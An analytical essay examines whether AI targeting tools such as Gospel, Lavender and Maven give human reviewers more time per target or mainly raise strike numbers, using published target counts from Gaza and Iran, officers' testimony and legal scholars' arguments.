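Shereshevsky's worry about the scale of lawful destruction rests on an argument he made with Yuval Shany, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. They argue that the law depends on armies' restraint more than its text suggests. Some of that restraint was moral or practical, and some came only from limited capacity. In their view, decision-support software increases that capacity, so armies' conduct moves closer to the limit of what the law allows. They worry most about wars in which hostility has already eroded the moral and practical restraint.

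Shereshevsky's argument concerns lawful strikes that people approve in good faith, so it does not depend on careless reviewers. Shereshevsky's own experiment with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross found no evidence of automation bias. The argument therefore bears on review time only if the number of reviewers does not keep up with the number of targets. An army that hired enough analysts and lawyers could examine every target properly and still destroy far more than before.

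Shany and Shereshevsky consider several remedies, including a stricter proportionality rule. It could presume an AI-assisted strike to be unlawful if the civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, or it could allow such strikes only against high-value targets. If few targets qualified as high-value, the second version would effectively cap the number of AI-assisted strikes and leave more time to review each target. Under the first version, reviewers would look hard at strikes above the threshold but might spend less time on those below it, treating them as already settled.

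Shereshevsky concedes that a high-value target would be difficult to define. The rule would also fail if it encouraged the defending side to place more of its fighters and equipment among civilians. He leaves open whether armies in bitter urban wars would cause much less destruction without the software, or would strike as widely as their staff could manage.

That last doubt favours the tools. If a commander had insisted on 25 targets a day from the invented team before it had the tool, collation would have taken all 100 hours and left no time for review. With the tool, the same 25 targets would get three and a half hours of review each. Anyone who compares AI-assisted targeting with an unhurried human process therefore has to show that the army would have taken its time without the tool.

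### Speed and the checks that slow work contains

Dorsey and Bo list speed, cognitive bias and system error among the things that can distort oversight of AI-assisted targeting. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) develop the argument further in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*. They argue that AI shortens the time for decisions and also increases the number of decisions people have to make, because it can generate or process thousands of suggestions.

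The time budget accounts for the growing number of decisions but not for the shorter deadline. If the commander wants an answer on the warehouse in 40 minutes, a reviewer with four and a half hours available can use only 40 minutes of that time. Several people could work on the folder at once, but they would have to divide a judgment that one person should be able to see in full.

Woodcock and Dorsey also question the distinction between collation and review. They defend friction, the slow and awkward steps in the process, as "space in which verification, doubt, and legal assessment occur". An analyst who spends four hours assembling a folder may notice, without setting out to check, that the newest picture of the building is two years old. If the old search included half an hour of this kind of incidental checking, and the tool removes it, then the original review really took an hour and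 a half. The invented team can then handle only 50 targets a day, instead of 67, before review falls below its old level.

At 20 targets a day the team would still be far better off with the tool. So the loss of friction defeats the case for AI only if the number of targets also rises a lot, the deadline is very short, or analysts notice things while searching that they would miss in a later review. The third possibility is plausible, but Woodcock and Dorsey offer no measurements of it. Assaad and Dorsey see a related danger that speeding up parts of the targeting cycle encourages staff to rely too heavily on unverified output.

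The standard of review may change. Woodcock and Dorsey fear that lawyers and commanders will quietly change their view of which precautions are feasible once a high tempo is normal. Human Rights Watch likewise warns that practices that accept limited human judgment could gradually weaken civilian protection. If 20 minutes became the usual length of a review, an army checking its own records would find no shortfall.

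### Does the rebound effect apply?

Economists use the term "rebound effect" for savings that lead to more consumption. In 1865 William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient engines had increased Britain's use of coal, since they made coal worth burning for more purposes. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) gives improved efficiency and elastic demand as the two conditions for a direct rebound effect. Demand is elastic when people want much more of something once it takes fewer resources to obtain. In targeting, the efficiency gain is the shorter collation time. The open question is how many more targets a commander wants when each takes one and a half staff hours instead of five.

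No author appears to have applied the idea to the legal review of individual targets. Davis comes closest when he describes how falling prices increased demand for sensors, intelligence and drones, but his subject is how armies mass their forces. Dorsey and Luke Moffett make a similar claim without the economists' term in the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), where they describe the result of AI as "not necessarily more accurate targeting, but more targets". But they attribute this to the tools widening the range of people and objects that armies regard as targets, whereas a rebound requires only that each target take less time.

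Outside war, *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) proposes a Jevons hypothesis for evaluation by machines. If automatic checks become cheap enough, organisations will run many that were not worth the cost before, but routine checks may become abundant while high-stakes evaluation stays scarce. A target that gets hundreds of automatic checks and five minutes of a lawyer's time would fit that description. The paper also warns against treating the analogy as a law, because a rebound depends on demand and complementary costs, among other things, and a compulsory half hour of legal review would be one of those costs.

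Unlike a factory owner, who can buy more coal, a commander can't quickly get more trained analysts. If targets rise from 20 to 120 a day, the extra 100 would need 150 hours with an hour's review each. The tool has freed only 70, so the other 80 hours have to come out of review time. With a fixed staff, a strong rebound therefore shortens reviews while total hours worked stay the same.

### How much cross-checking would cost

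Sylvia took a middle position in his first RUSI article. He expected commanders to want several people to cross-check an AI suggestion before a strike, which would occupy many analysts and cancel "at least some of the efficiency gained". He noted that the IDF said it aimed for a complete match between Gospel's recommendation and a human analyst's.

If two more analysts on the invented team each spend an hour checking every target, each target takes three and a half hours of work, and the team handles about 29 a day instead of 67. That is still over 40 per cent more than before the tool, and each target gets three hours of review instead of one. If an analyst instead has to rebuild the case from the raw intelligence without seeing the machine's answer, the four-hour search is needed again, and the team handles only 18 targets a day, fewer than it did without the tool.

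Serious cross-checking would use up much of the time saved, but an army could still end up with both faster targeting and closer scrutiny. Sylvia could not show that commanders would ask for such checks. Full agreement between the analyst and the machine also means little if the analyst sees the machine's answer first and draws on the same data. Sylvia wrote in the same article that Israeli military lawyers must approve every target, even if there are hundreds in a day. With ten hours of lawyers' time, 300 targets would get two minutes each.

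Nearly nine months into the war, Sylvia had become more pessimistic. In RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, he still thought that AI could refine targeting, but concluded that Israel had used it to expand and speed up its strikes. Because there were so many strikes, he thought it unlikely that a lawyer had rigorously examined each one. Legal advice might have been only a yes or no on whether the predicted deaths were within an accepted rate. He acknowledged that outsiders cannot fully test the reports without access to the IDF's systems. The strength of his inference about the lawyers also depends on how many there were.

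### What to look for

A high target count is consistent with most of these theories, since an army may have added reviewers as it added targets. To tell those theories apart, readers also need the number of analysts and lawyers, or direct evidence of the time they spent reviewing targets.

| Theory | What to expect if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment becomes more valuable (Goldfarb and Lindsay) | Armies add analysts and lawyers as they adopt the tools | Targets grow much faster than the review staff |
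| Policy, aircraft or munitions cap the strikes | Target numbers hold steady and reviews get longer, unless the staff shrinks | Commanders relax the caps, or proposals multiply beneath them |
| Capacity no longer restrains armies (Shany and Shereshevsky) | Many more lawful strikes, with shorter reviews only if staffing lags | Armies without the tools strike as widely in similar wars |
| Speed squeezes out checking (Woodcock and Dorsey) | Shorter reviews and more undetected errors as the tempo rises | Reviewers catch planted errors as often at a high tempo as at a low one |
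| Cheaper targets create more demand (rebound) | Targets rise until staff hours run out, and then reviews shorten | Commanders leave spare capacity unused |
| Cross-checking absorbs the gain (RUSI) | A modest rise in targets, with several people checking each | One brief check per target |

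## Target counts in Gaza and Iran

Israel and the United States often publish target counts, but no army publishes the hours its staff spend on review. The counts measure different things. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) distinguishes between targets hit, strikes carried out and munitions dropped. The London-based group, which monitors civilian harm, notes that one strike often releases several munitions, that several strikes may hit one target, and that armies follow no common standard for reporting these figures. A target count may also refer to targets that staff have proposed, that a commander has approved or that forces have hit. Reviewers must handle every proposal, but nearly all published totals cover only hits.

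### Kochavi's comparison and the earlier Gaza wars

The most quoted Israeli figure is an exception, because it is a count of targets generated. Aviv Kochavi, the former IDF chief of staff, gave it in a 2023 Ynetnews interview, *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*. He said the IDF used to produce 50 targets in Gaza a year, and that once the AI in its targeting directorate was running, the directorate generated 100 new ones a day in the May 2021 war. Forces attacked half of these.

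Taken literally, that is a 730-fold increase. Kochavi gave a smaller figure in November 2022, while still in office. JNS's *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month’* quotes him as saying that the IDF now needed only "a month or two, depending on the arena" to identify as many targets as it used to in a year, a six- to twelvefold increase. Both statements may be accurate, since the 2023 one compares a whole year with a few days of war. The baseline of 50 may also have been unusually low, since in the translation that +972 Magazine printed, Kochavi said only that there "were times" when the IDF created 50 targets a year.

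The directorate had several hundred staff. If it had 300, each of the 100 daily targets took three staff-days, a lot of labour for a process that critics call almost automatic. Kochavi did not say how much of that labour went into finding targets and how much into judging them.

His figure accounts for only part of the bombing in 2021. At 100 a day, eleven days would produce at most 1,100 new targets, of which forces would have attacked about 550. The IDF struck about 1,500 targets in that war, so at least 950 must have come from elsewhere, presumably lists compiled beforehand.

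+972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* compares the number of targets attacked in earlier wars in Gaza with the number the IDF spokesperson gave for the first 35 days after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

| War in Gaza | Days | Targets attacked | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
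| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| From October 2023 | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

The IDF attacked more than twice as many targets a day in late 2023 as in any earlier war. It first used Gospel in operations in 2021, yet it attacked fewer targets a day that year than in 2008 or 2012, so having the tool did not by itself raise the pace.

By October 2023 the rules had also changed. The New York Times investigation *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) describes an order of 7 October that let mid-ranking officers attack the lowest-ranking fighters and risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. It drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. Under the order, thousands of people and places that had never been a priority in earlier wars became eligible targets. Of the 2,687 targets that the IDF reported bombing in the first five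 days, 1,329 were what +972's sources call power targets, mainly high-rises and public buildings. Such buildings can be found without AI, though linking one to Hamas may take some searching.

The directorate had already identified several thousand targets before the war, according to Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy*. Eleven officers and officials told Kingsley that the air force went through much of this vetted list within days. In earlier wars, that might have ended the bombing. +972's sources said that the air force, making 100 to 200 attacks a day, had run out of targets of military value after ten days in 2021 and three weeks in 2014.

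In 2023 the Israeli air force kept bombing Gaza, and intelligence units had to find new targets during the fighting. AI tools probably did most to raise the number of targets at this stage. Five officers told Kingsley that the army encouraged many of them to propose a certain number of targets each day. Such goals give staff a reason to use any time they save to propose more targets.

It is unclear how many targets the directorate produced. Ynetnews put its output at about 150 a day in early November 2023, a rate that would have yielded nearly 27,000 by 2 April 2024. But the IDF's *32,000 Air Targets Struck* (2024) reports that the target centre had marked only a little over 3,600 targets during the war up to that date, while about 32,000 had been struck from the air in Gaza. The IDF describes the 3,600 as targets marked as threats, which may be a narrower category. If it is not, most targets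 reached the air force from the pre-war list or by other routes, such as requests from troops.

Breaking Defense's *Israeli Air Force struck 31,000 targets in four months of war* (2024) reports that aircraft carried out 7,000 "lightning strikes" in Gaza for ground forces that faced an immediate threat or had an urgent request. Schmitt concedes that the software may be of little use in such cases.

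The pace of strikes fell after the first weeks. By late February 2024 the air force had hit 29,000 targets in Gaza, an average of about 213 a day. The April total implies about 70 a day over the next six weeks. The IDF's *Operational Targets* (2024) gives a total of about 40,300 by 25 September, or about 47 a day since April, fewer than in any of the earlier wars. If the number of reviewers had stayed the same, each target that summer could have had more than four times as much review as in the first months. Schmitt's argument depends on conditions like these. Kingsley reports that from November 2023 Israel began to conserve ammunition and tightened some of its rules. Both steps would have slowed the strikes with or without AI.

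### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The XVIII Airborne Corps, a US Army headquarters that deploys at short notice, developed the Maven Smart System through exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which troops practised finding possible targets, narrowing them down to lawful ones, assigning them to units and firing at practice targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) gives the best-known American figure, which is about staff. It reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's cell for urgent targets, which had more than 2,000 staff to draw on.

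Later versions of the comparison come from this passage. CSIS quotes it in full, and CSET, the Georgetown centre where Probasco works, shortened it in 2026 to a team of 20 doing what had required a team of 2,000. Probasco based the study on interviews and observation of one exercise in June 2023. Probasco does not define performance or give an error rate, so readers cannot tell whether the 20 people matched the older cell's care as well as its speed. General Michael "Erik" Kurilla, who commanded the corps during part of this work, judged the developers' progress by targeting efficiency.

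The exercise supports the claim that the tools cut collation time. But it counts against the premise that the time saved goes to the people who review targets, because the corps used the saving to cut 1,980 people from the cell rather than have them examine targets more closely.

The most favourable figure anyone has supplied for Schmitt's argument comes from Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director. In a March 2026 interview quoted by CSIS, he said that before these tools people spent about 3 per cent of their time analysing data and 97 per cent getting it together. If this was true of the 2003 cell, an army that kept all 2,000 people on the same number of targets, and had software do all the collation, could have given each target more than thirty times as much analysis.

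But 3 per cent of 2,000 people's time equals the full-time work of 60 people, and 20 people who only analysed could supply a third of that. Cukor was speaking loosely, and about the period in general, and the software may do part of the analysis itself. Even so, for the same number of targets, cutting the cell from 2,000 people to 20 reduces human review unless the old cell spent less than 1 per cent of its time on review.

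An army could move some of the displaced staff into review. Probasco does not report that anyone did, and the corps may never have had 2,000 targeting staff to move.

Probasco writes that Army leaders hoped the extra speed would let firing units make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, choosing some targets and dismissing others. If a cell of 20 people divided the targets among themselves, each decision would get 72 seconds on average.

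### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

Kurilla later led US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. Speaking at Vanderbilt University in April 2026, he said the command had built a system to "dynamically prosecute over a thousand targets every 24 hours", with the capacity for more, and Admiral Cooper was using it against Iran. To prosecute a target means to attack it, so he was describing a capacity to strike. Lyngaas reports the speech for CNN in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*.

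In the same speech, Kurilla said that gathering and analysing data had held back operations in Afghanistan in the late 2000s and early 2010s. Data analytics, and later AI, then meant US forces could carry out dramatically more strikes. Kurilla, a general who oversaw the building of the system, thus presents the gain mainly as more strikes. Lyngaas adds that more data required more people to review and approve targets, as Goldfarb and Lindsay would expect, but does not say how many the military added.

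US forces reached Kurilla's rate on the first day of the war, 28 February 2026. CSIS writes that they used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the system existed. The figure is less well documented than its frequent repetition suggests. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, describes it as reported and cites Forbes. CSIS does not explain the baseline for the tenfold increase. The US military, quoted by Airwars, said it used about twice as much firepower that day as on the first day in Iraq in 2003.

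The total for the first four days is better sourced. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a sworn declaration that US forces had used AI to send over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* confirmed that the declaration was authentic. Cooper put the total at more than 5,500 by 11 March, according to DefenseScoop, and Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. All these figures are for targets hit.

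The campaign averaged about 340 targets a day. If the first-day figure of a thousand is right, the rate was about 330 a day for the next three days, 500 a day in the following week, and just under 300 a day after that. A CSIS estimate reported by Al-Monitor (2026) is similar, at 300 to 500 a day once the campaign had settled down after three weeks. The first day was an opening surge, as in Israel's bombing of Lebanon in September 2024, which had 1,600 targets in the first 24 hours and 280 a day later that week, according to Airwars.

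Airwars also compared the opening of the war with the campaign against Islamic State that began in 2014. The United States and Israel together hit about 4,000 targets in Iran in 100 hours, whereas the US-led coalition reported just over 3,000 in its first six months. The IDF announced 500 targets on the first day, and Airwars estimated the Israeli half of the 4,000 by assuming that this rate continued.

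The two armies' target counts should not be added together when measuring review, because each army had its own staff checking targets. The American figures alone are 500 targets a day in Iran and about 17 a day for the coalition, still a thirtyfold difference. Much of that difference must come from the kind of war, since the attack on Iran was a surprise attack on a state with bases, missile sites and ministries, while the coalition was fighting an armed group living among civilians. Deptula's account of 45-day approvals comes from the coalition campaign.

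Two campaigns by US Central Command make a more useful comparison. The command was already using Maven in 2024, with 179 data sources, according to CSIS. In 2025 US forces bombed the Houthi movement in Yemen for 52 days and hit a little over 1,000 targets, just under 20 a day in Airwars' analysis. Less than a year later, the command hit about 17 times as many a day in Iran. The software had improved, but probably not enough to explain the increase. The number of targets a command hits with these tools evidently depends a great deal on what its government has asked it to do.

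Targets became scarce even in Iran. According to an Axios report cited in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Cooper told his superiors in July that the list of designated targets "had been mostly exhausted". A command in that position can examine the remaining candidates at length, or it can broaden its criteria for what is worth striking, as Israel did in October 2023. By contrast, shortly before the Iran war, Army Times (2026) reported US Army leaders' warning that a future war in Europe could mean 1,500 targets a day.

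### Review time at a thousand targets a day

If 20 reviewers each spent 12 hours a day only judging targets, they would have 240 hours in total. At 1,000 targets a day, that is 14.4 person-minutes per target.

The number of reviewers is an assumption based on the size of the exercise cell. Nobody has published how many people reviewed targets for the war with Iran, and the result is directly proportional to that number.

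| Reviewers (assumed) | At 340 targets a day | At 500 a day | At 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 minutes | 14 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 20 | 42 minutes | 29 minutes | 14.4 minutes |
| 84 | 3 hours | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| 200 | 7 hours | 4 hours 48 minutes | 2 hours 24 minutes |

The first column of times uses the average for the 38 days. A command fighting a war of this size may well have had several times 20 reviewers, so 14.4 minutes is not an estimate of the time actually spent on each target. At Kurilla's rate, a command would need 84 people doing no other work to give each target one hour of one person's time, and twice as many if an analyst and a lawyer must each spend an hour.

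The calculation overstates the review time per target if staff proposed more targets than forces struck. At Kochavi's ratio of two targets generated for each one attacked, 20 reviewers would have 7.2 minutes for each proposal. The calculation understates the time for targets that staff had reviewed in advance. If the same 20 people had spent 50 days before the war reviewing the first day's 1,000 targets, each target would have received 12 hours of review.

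Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review the intelligence on a target is "exceedingly small". This may be true of the busiest days, but he gave no figure, and checking his claim against the strike totals would require knowing how many reviewers there were.

### Old targets, uneven units and missing hours

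Israel prepared extensively in advance. Ynetnews' *This is how the IDF's ‘target bank’ was built for Iran* describes teams with hundreds of intelligence staff, each team responsible for one category of target, working on the list for months before the war. The number of possible targets had grown by "hundreds of percent" since Israel's 12-day war with Iran in June 2025. The Jerusalem Post reports an IDF figure of over 5,000 new targets. By early March 2026, according to Ynetnews, the IDF had struck only dozens of targets that it had not previously defined as objectives. Most of the others could have been reviewed at any time in the preceding eight months, so the number struck on a given day is weak evidence about their review.

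Ynetnews also reports that the targeting staff had grown in recent years, which is evidence in the tools' favour. Whether each target got more attention depends on how fast the staff grew relative to the target list, and the IDF did not say by what percentage the staff grew.

Early reviews also go out of date. A military source told Ynetnews that Iran had moved headquarters, missiles and senior figures since June 2025. Outdated intelligence reportedly contributed to the US strike on a school in Minab on the first day of the war. A target that passed review in the autumn needs a second review shortly before the strike, and when a thousand targets are to be struck in one day, reviewers have only a few hours to recheck them all.

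The units used in these counts are also unclear. Breaking Defense notes that the IDF do not define "target" in their totals. An airbase could count as one target with one long review, or as forty targets with a short review each. The meaning of "strike" is unclear too. In early March the IDF announced 2,500 strikes on Iran with more than 5,000 bombs, but a later summary carried by The Jerusalem Post gives just over 800 airstrikes with about 16,000 munitions. The later summary has about three times as many munitions but only a third as many strikes, so the figures must measure different things. Journalists also mix the units. In Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026), Stanley's "13,000 targets in 38 days" also appears as 13,000 airstrikes.

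The totals are better evidence of what armies did with their extra capacity. In the opening weeks of both wars, commanders with faster collation struck targets at far higher rates than in their earlier campaigns, and Kochavi and Kurilla both cited the higher numbers as the achievement. This weakens the assumption that reviewers will spend the time saved on existing targets. The armies may also have added reviewers, and they have not published how many, so the totals do not establish that each target got less review than before.

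Defenders of the tools have no better data. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", partly because users can check the labels that AI puts on images, but it gives no figure for how often they do. Stanley told a technology conference that a human always analyses the situation and applies "legal intent", but he did not say how long the human spends on this.

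A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that classified use of the Maven software rose by 89 per cent from one month to the next during the air war, and that daily use at one point reached about 20 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. Staff may have used it partly to check targets more carefully and surely used it partly to find more of them, but the Pentagon has published no breakdown.

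## What soldiers and armies say about the time spent on each target

Armies do not publish how long their reviewers spend on each target, but some reviewers have spoken about it. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) attributes the best-known figure for Gaza, 20 seconds per target, to a single Israeli intelligence officer. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for the article, which appeared in +972 Magazine and Local Call. All six had served in the war and had direct experience of using AI to generate human targets.

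The officer, whom +972 Magazine calls B., used the 20 seconds only to check that the person Lavender had marked as a suspected junior militant was a man. The army assumed that the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad had no women in their ranks, so if the person was a woman, Lavender had probably made a mistake. B. said it did not take long to tell a man's voice from a woman's. He did dozens of these checks a day and felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". If the person was a man, there was permission to bomb him, "subject to an examination of collateral damage". By B.'s account, this examination followed his check, so people spent more than 20 seconds in total on a target.

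Other officers supported B.'s description of the check. According to the article, several sources said that confirming the target's sex was the only human check on identity before the air force bombed a suspected junior militant's house. Only B. gave the figure of 20 seconds.

Dozens of targets a day do not by themselves explain why B.'s checks lasted only 20 seconds. Fifty such checks take about 17 minutes. In a 12-hour shift, he could have spent about 14 minutes on each, though he may have had other duties. According to B., the officers had come to regard checking the target's sex as "enough".

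### How the army came to trust the list

The officers said that in earlier wars the army attacked people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and an officer had to "incriminate" each one first. That meant cross-checking the evidence that the man was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, finding his address and contact details, and working out when he was at home. Staff could do this by hand because there were only a few dozen names. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army made every member of the military wing a target, whatever his rank, and the list grew to tens of thousands.

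At first Lavender was only an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected, and found that it had correctly identified a Hamas affiliation in 90 per cent of cases. The army then authorised officers to adopt Lavender's lists wholesale. The sources told +972 Magazine that from then on they had to treat its output essentially as an order.

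The sample measured the tool's overall accuracy fairly precisely. If it contained 300 people, the margin of error on the 90 per cent figure was a little over three percentage points. The army could infer from it that about one name in ten was wrong, but not which ones. One officer described the resulting attitude, which was that the statistics were good enough to go ahead "even if you don't know for sure that the machine is right".

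The 90 per cent figure also applied only to the list as it stood when staff took the sample. According to the sources, Lavender rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant, and the army chooses the rating at which a person becomes a target. B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". A lower threshold adds people with weaker evidence against them, so the error rate should rise. B. remembered that the system then started to list police officers and civil defence workers. Affiliation with Hamas is also broader than membership of its military wing, and only membership of the military wing makes a person a lawful target at all times.

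Checking the target's sex could catch few of Lavender's mistakes. The sources said the people it misidentified as militants included militants' relatives, men who shared an operative's name and nickname, and people using a militant's old phone. If a militant had given his phone to his wife, B. would have heard a woman and stopped, but the check would not have caught the mistake if the phone had gone to his son or brother.

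### What the officers say about the saved time

B. gave the most direct testimony available on how the army used the time that the software saved. He said the army did not require independent review of Lavender's assessments because it wanted to save time and produce large numbers of human targets without obstacles. He said his superiors constantly pressed for more targets: "They really shouted at us."

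The pressure seems to have started at the top. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) retells an exchange first published in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. About two days into the war, Herzi Halevi, the army's chief of staff, told ministers that aircraft had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and Halevi explained that the army had not approved that many. Netanyahu replied that he did not care about targets. The story is second-hand and comes from an opinion essay, but it includes a point in the army's favour, because Halevi still treated the lack of approval as a reason not to strike.

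Another officer +972 Magazine interviewed defended the short checks as a sensible use of staff. He said verification was worth an officer's time when the target was a senior commander, but for a junior militant "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it". According to B., the system marked 37,000 people at its peak. One officer could have made the 20-second check on all of them in 206 hours. Giving each an hour would have taken 100 analysts, working 12 hours a day, about a month. That would have been a heavy burden in wartime but possible for a large intelligence service, so the officer was right to describe the short checks as a choice.

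This testimony is strong evidence against the assumption that reviewers will spend saved time on the targets they already have. It does not establish that any particular target got less review than before. Junior militants had not been on the list in earlier wars, so their reviews did not get shorter. Senior commanders may have been reviewed for as long as before, and officers may even have had more time for them because the juniors took so little. None of the six said so, and none compared the hours spent on a senior commander before and after Lavender.

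### What the army says its procedures require

*The Guardian* also received the officers' accounts, as Fortune (2024) reported, and the IDF rejected them in a written reply to the newspaper. It cited the same rules as in its public statement that June, including the analyst's independent examination and the individual assessment of each strike. In the June statement, the IDF also said that analysts cannot identify a person as a target solely because he is in the Lavender database.

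The IDF described its rules, writing that analysts "must" conduct examinations and that procedures "require" assessments, but it did not say how long either takes or how often staff skipped them in October 2023. Elliott noticed that the army did not explicitly deny the 20-second check. B. could have been breaking the directive, his superiors could have suspended it for junior militants, or they could have counted listening to a voice as the examination. The third explanation would make both accounts literally true, though few people would call that check independent.

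In its reply to *The Guardian*, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether a person is one. That is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture, footage of which +972 Magazine obtained. In it, the head of a data science centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said that his staff ranked the results and set a threshold, and that the system had helped to find missile squad commanders in May 2021. He did not name the system, and he insisted that people made the decisions. The lecture supports the anonymous officers' account of how the tool worked, but it does not show how long anyone spent checking its results.

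The most detailed outside description of the legal step predates either tool's use in the Gaza war. It comes from *Inside IDF Targeting* (Articles of War, 2023) by John Merriam, a US Army colonel and military lawyer. In 2015, he and Michael Schmitt visited IDF headquarters at several levels, at the IDF's invitation, and interviewed its lawyers and commanders. He wrote that lawyers from the army's International Law Department reviewed each target that planners proposed. They determined whether it was a military objective, looked for proportionality problems, and advised on other legal limits. When fighting broke out, more lawyers joined them, including reservists.

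Merriam's account is useful evidence that the Israeli system had a lawyer for each planned target and a way of adding lawyers in wartime. He did not say how many targets each lawyer handled or how long a review took. He said he had no inside information about the strikes then under way, and he expected the scale of the new war to test the army's ability to gather the intelligence it needed.

i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026), published in September, reports the longest official list of steps, which has seven stages. It comes from a military official responding to *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor whose title is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. The official said that the intelligence officers in the film had worked only in the first stage. On this account, an analyst's high estimate of civilian deaths is weak evidence about the eventual strike, because later staff may change the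 weapon or the timing, or use newer evacuation data. The official had not seen the whole film and did not say how long any stage takes.

### Whether the later steps could make up for a short first one

Schmitt had already made a more general version of this reply in June 2024. In a piece for the Lieber Institute, he wrote that criticism of the 20-second checks seemed to him isolated from its context, because reviewing Lavender's output "is but one step in that process". A fair assessment, he wrote, would also have to consider how the database produces its output and what happens afterwards.

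He is right that a careful process can include a short step. Airport staff can safely glance at a boarding pass for two seconds, but only because somebody else examines the passport. Likewise, a short step among the seven stages is safe only if another stage can catch the mistakes it misses. Suppose Lavender has marked a man because he uses a phone that once belonged to a militant. The right-hand column below gives an assessment of where that mistake could be discovered.

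| Stage, as the official described it | What staff do | Could they discover that he is the wrong man? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intelligence analysis | Gather and cross-reference sources | Yes, if the analyst opens the raw intelligence |
| 2. Intelligence verification | A second intelligence officer verifies the material and decides whether to designate the target | Yes, if the officer does more than read the analyst's conclusion |
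| 3. Operational planning | Choose the munition, timing and desired effect | Unlikely, since the planners are not intelligence staff |
| 4. Legal review | Assess legality, set conditions or return the plan | Only if the lawyers question the facts as well as the law |
| 5. Command decision | Weigh civilian harm against military advantage | Only if someone tells the commander about the doubt |
| 6. Real-time assessment | Check new surveillance or intelligence before the strike | Perhaps, but it is better suited to finding that he is not at home |
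| 7. Post-strike review | A separate unit assesses the outcome | Yes, but too late for him |

Most of the later stages deal with questions other than whether the man is a militant. If he is not, a planner can still choose a suitable bomb, and a commander can weigh the civilian harm against a military advantage that does not exist. Schmitt's reply succeeds only if someone after B. asked again whether the man was a militant. That person needed access to the intercepted calls or other raw material, preferably including some evidence that Lavender had not already used. They also needed enough time to study it and the power to take the name off the list. The second stage, in which another intelligence officer verifies the material, fits this description best.

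The later checks would also have had to be very accurate. If 1,000 men passed B.'s check and 100 of them were not militants, later reviewers would have to find 91 of those 100, without rejecting any of the other 900, to reduce the share of wrong names to one per cent. If half an hour per man were enough, this would take 500 hours, nearly 90 times as long as B.'s checks on the same men. Most of the review would therefore have to happen somewhere that none of the six officers described.

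There is some evidence that later reviewers refused targets. Elliott reports that Tal Mimran, an Israeli legal scholar, claims lawyers and commanders at times rejected the machine's proposals and sent them back. A working review should produce such rejections, but Mimran gives no rejection rate and does not separate refusals over a man's identity from refusals over the number of civilians in the building.

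Another point in Schmitt's essay for the Lieber Institute makes his own reply harder to defend. He writes that people can verify some targets very quickly, such as a rocket launcher, but that others take far more effort, such as a person who may be taking part in hostilities but is not fighting at that moment. A suspected junior militant at home with his family is similarly hard to verify. Merriam reported that the IDF accepts the rule that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, and applies it by asking what is reasonable given the available information. Reviewers who follow that rule have to resolve the doubt about each man, and they cannot do so with an error rate for the whole list.

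Schmitt calls it "especially troubling" if analysts accepted whatever the systems generated. He suggests this could result from laziness, a dismissive attitude to verification, bias towards machines or incompetence. Better training and discipline might correct all of these. But B. described a protocol under which even a conscientious officer who did exactly what the army asked would spend 20 seconds on each man.

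### How many minutes the lawyers had

In an April 2024 essay, Elliott tried to reconcile the two sides. He thinks the IDF correctly describes what the tools are for and how the process should work, while the anonymous officers describe what happened in practice. He suggests that the army built the tools to help analysts, then began using them to validate targets after the shock of 7 October. This fits the +972 article, in which the officers said that Lavender was an auxiliary tool until the army approved its lists wholesale. But Elliott relied on that article, so it does not independently confirm his explanation.

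Elliott also tried to estimate the lawyers' workload. The air force announced 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of bombing, or 36 an hour. Mimran had estimated that at most 50 lawyers were available. Allowing for shifts, other duties and people who had not yet reported, Elliott guessed that about ten were on duty for targeting at any time. He found it implausible that so few could review targets diligently at that rate.

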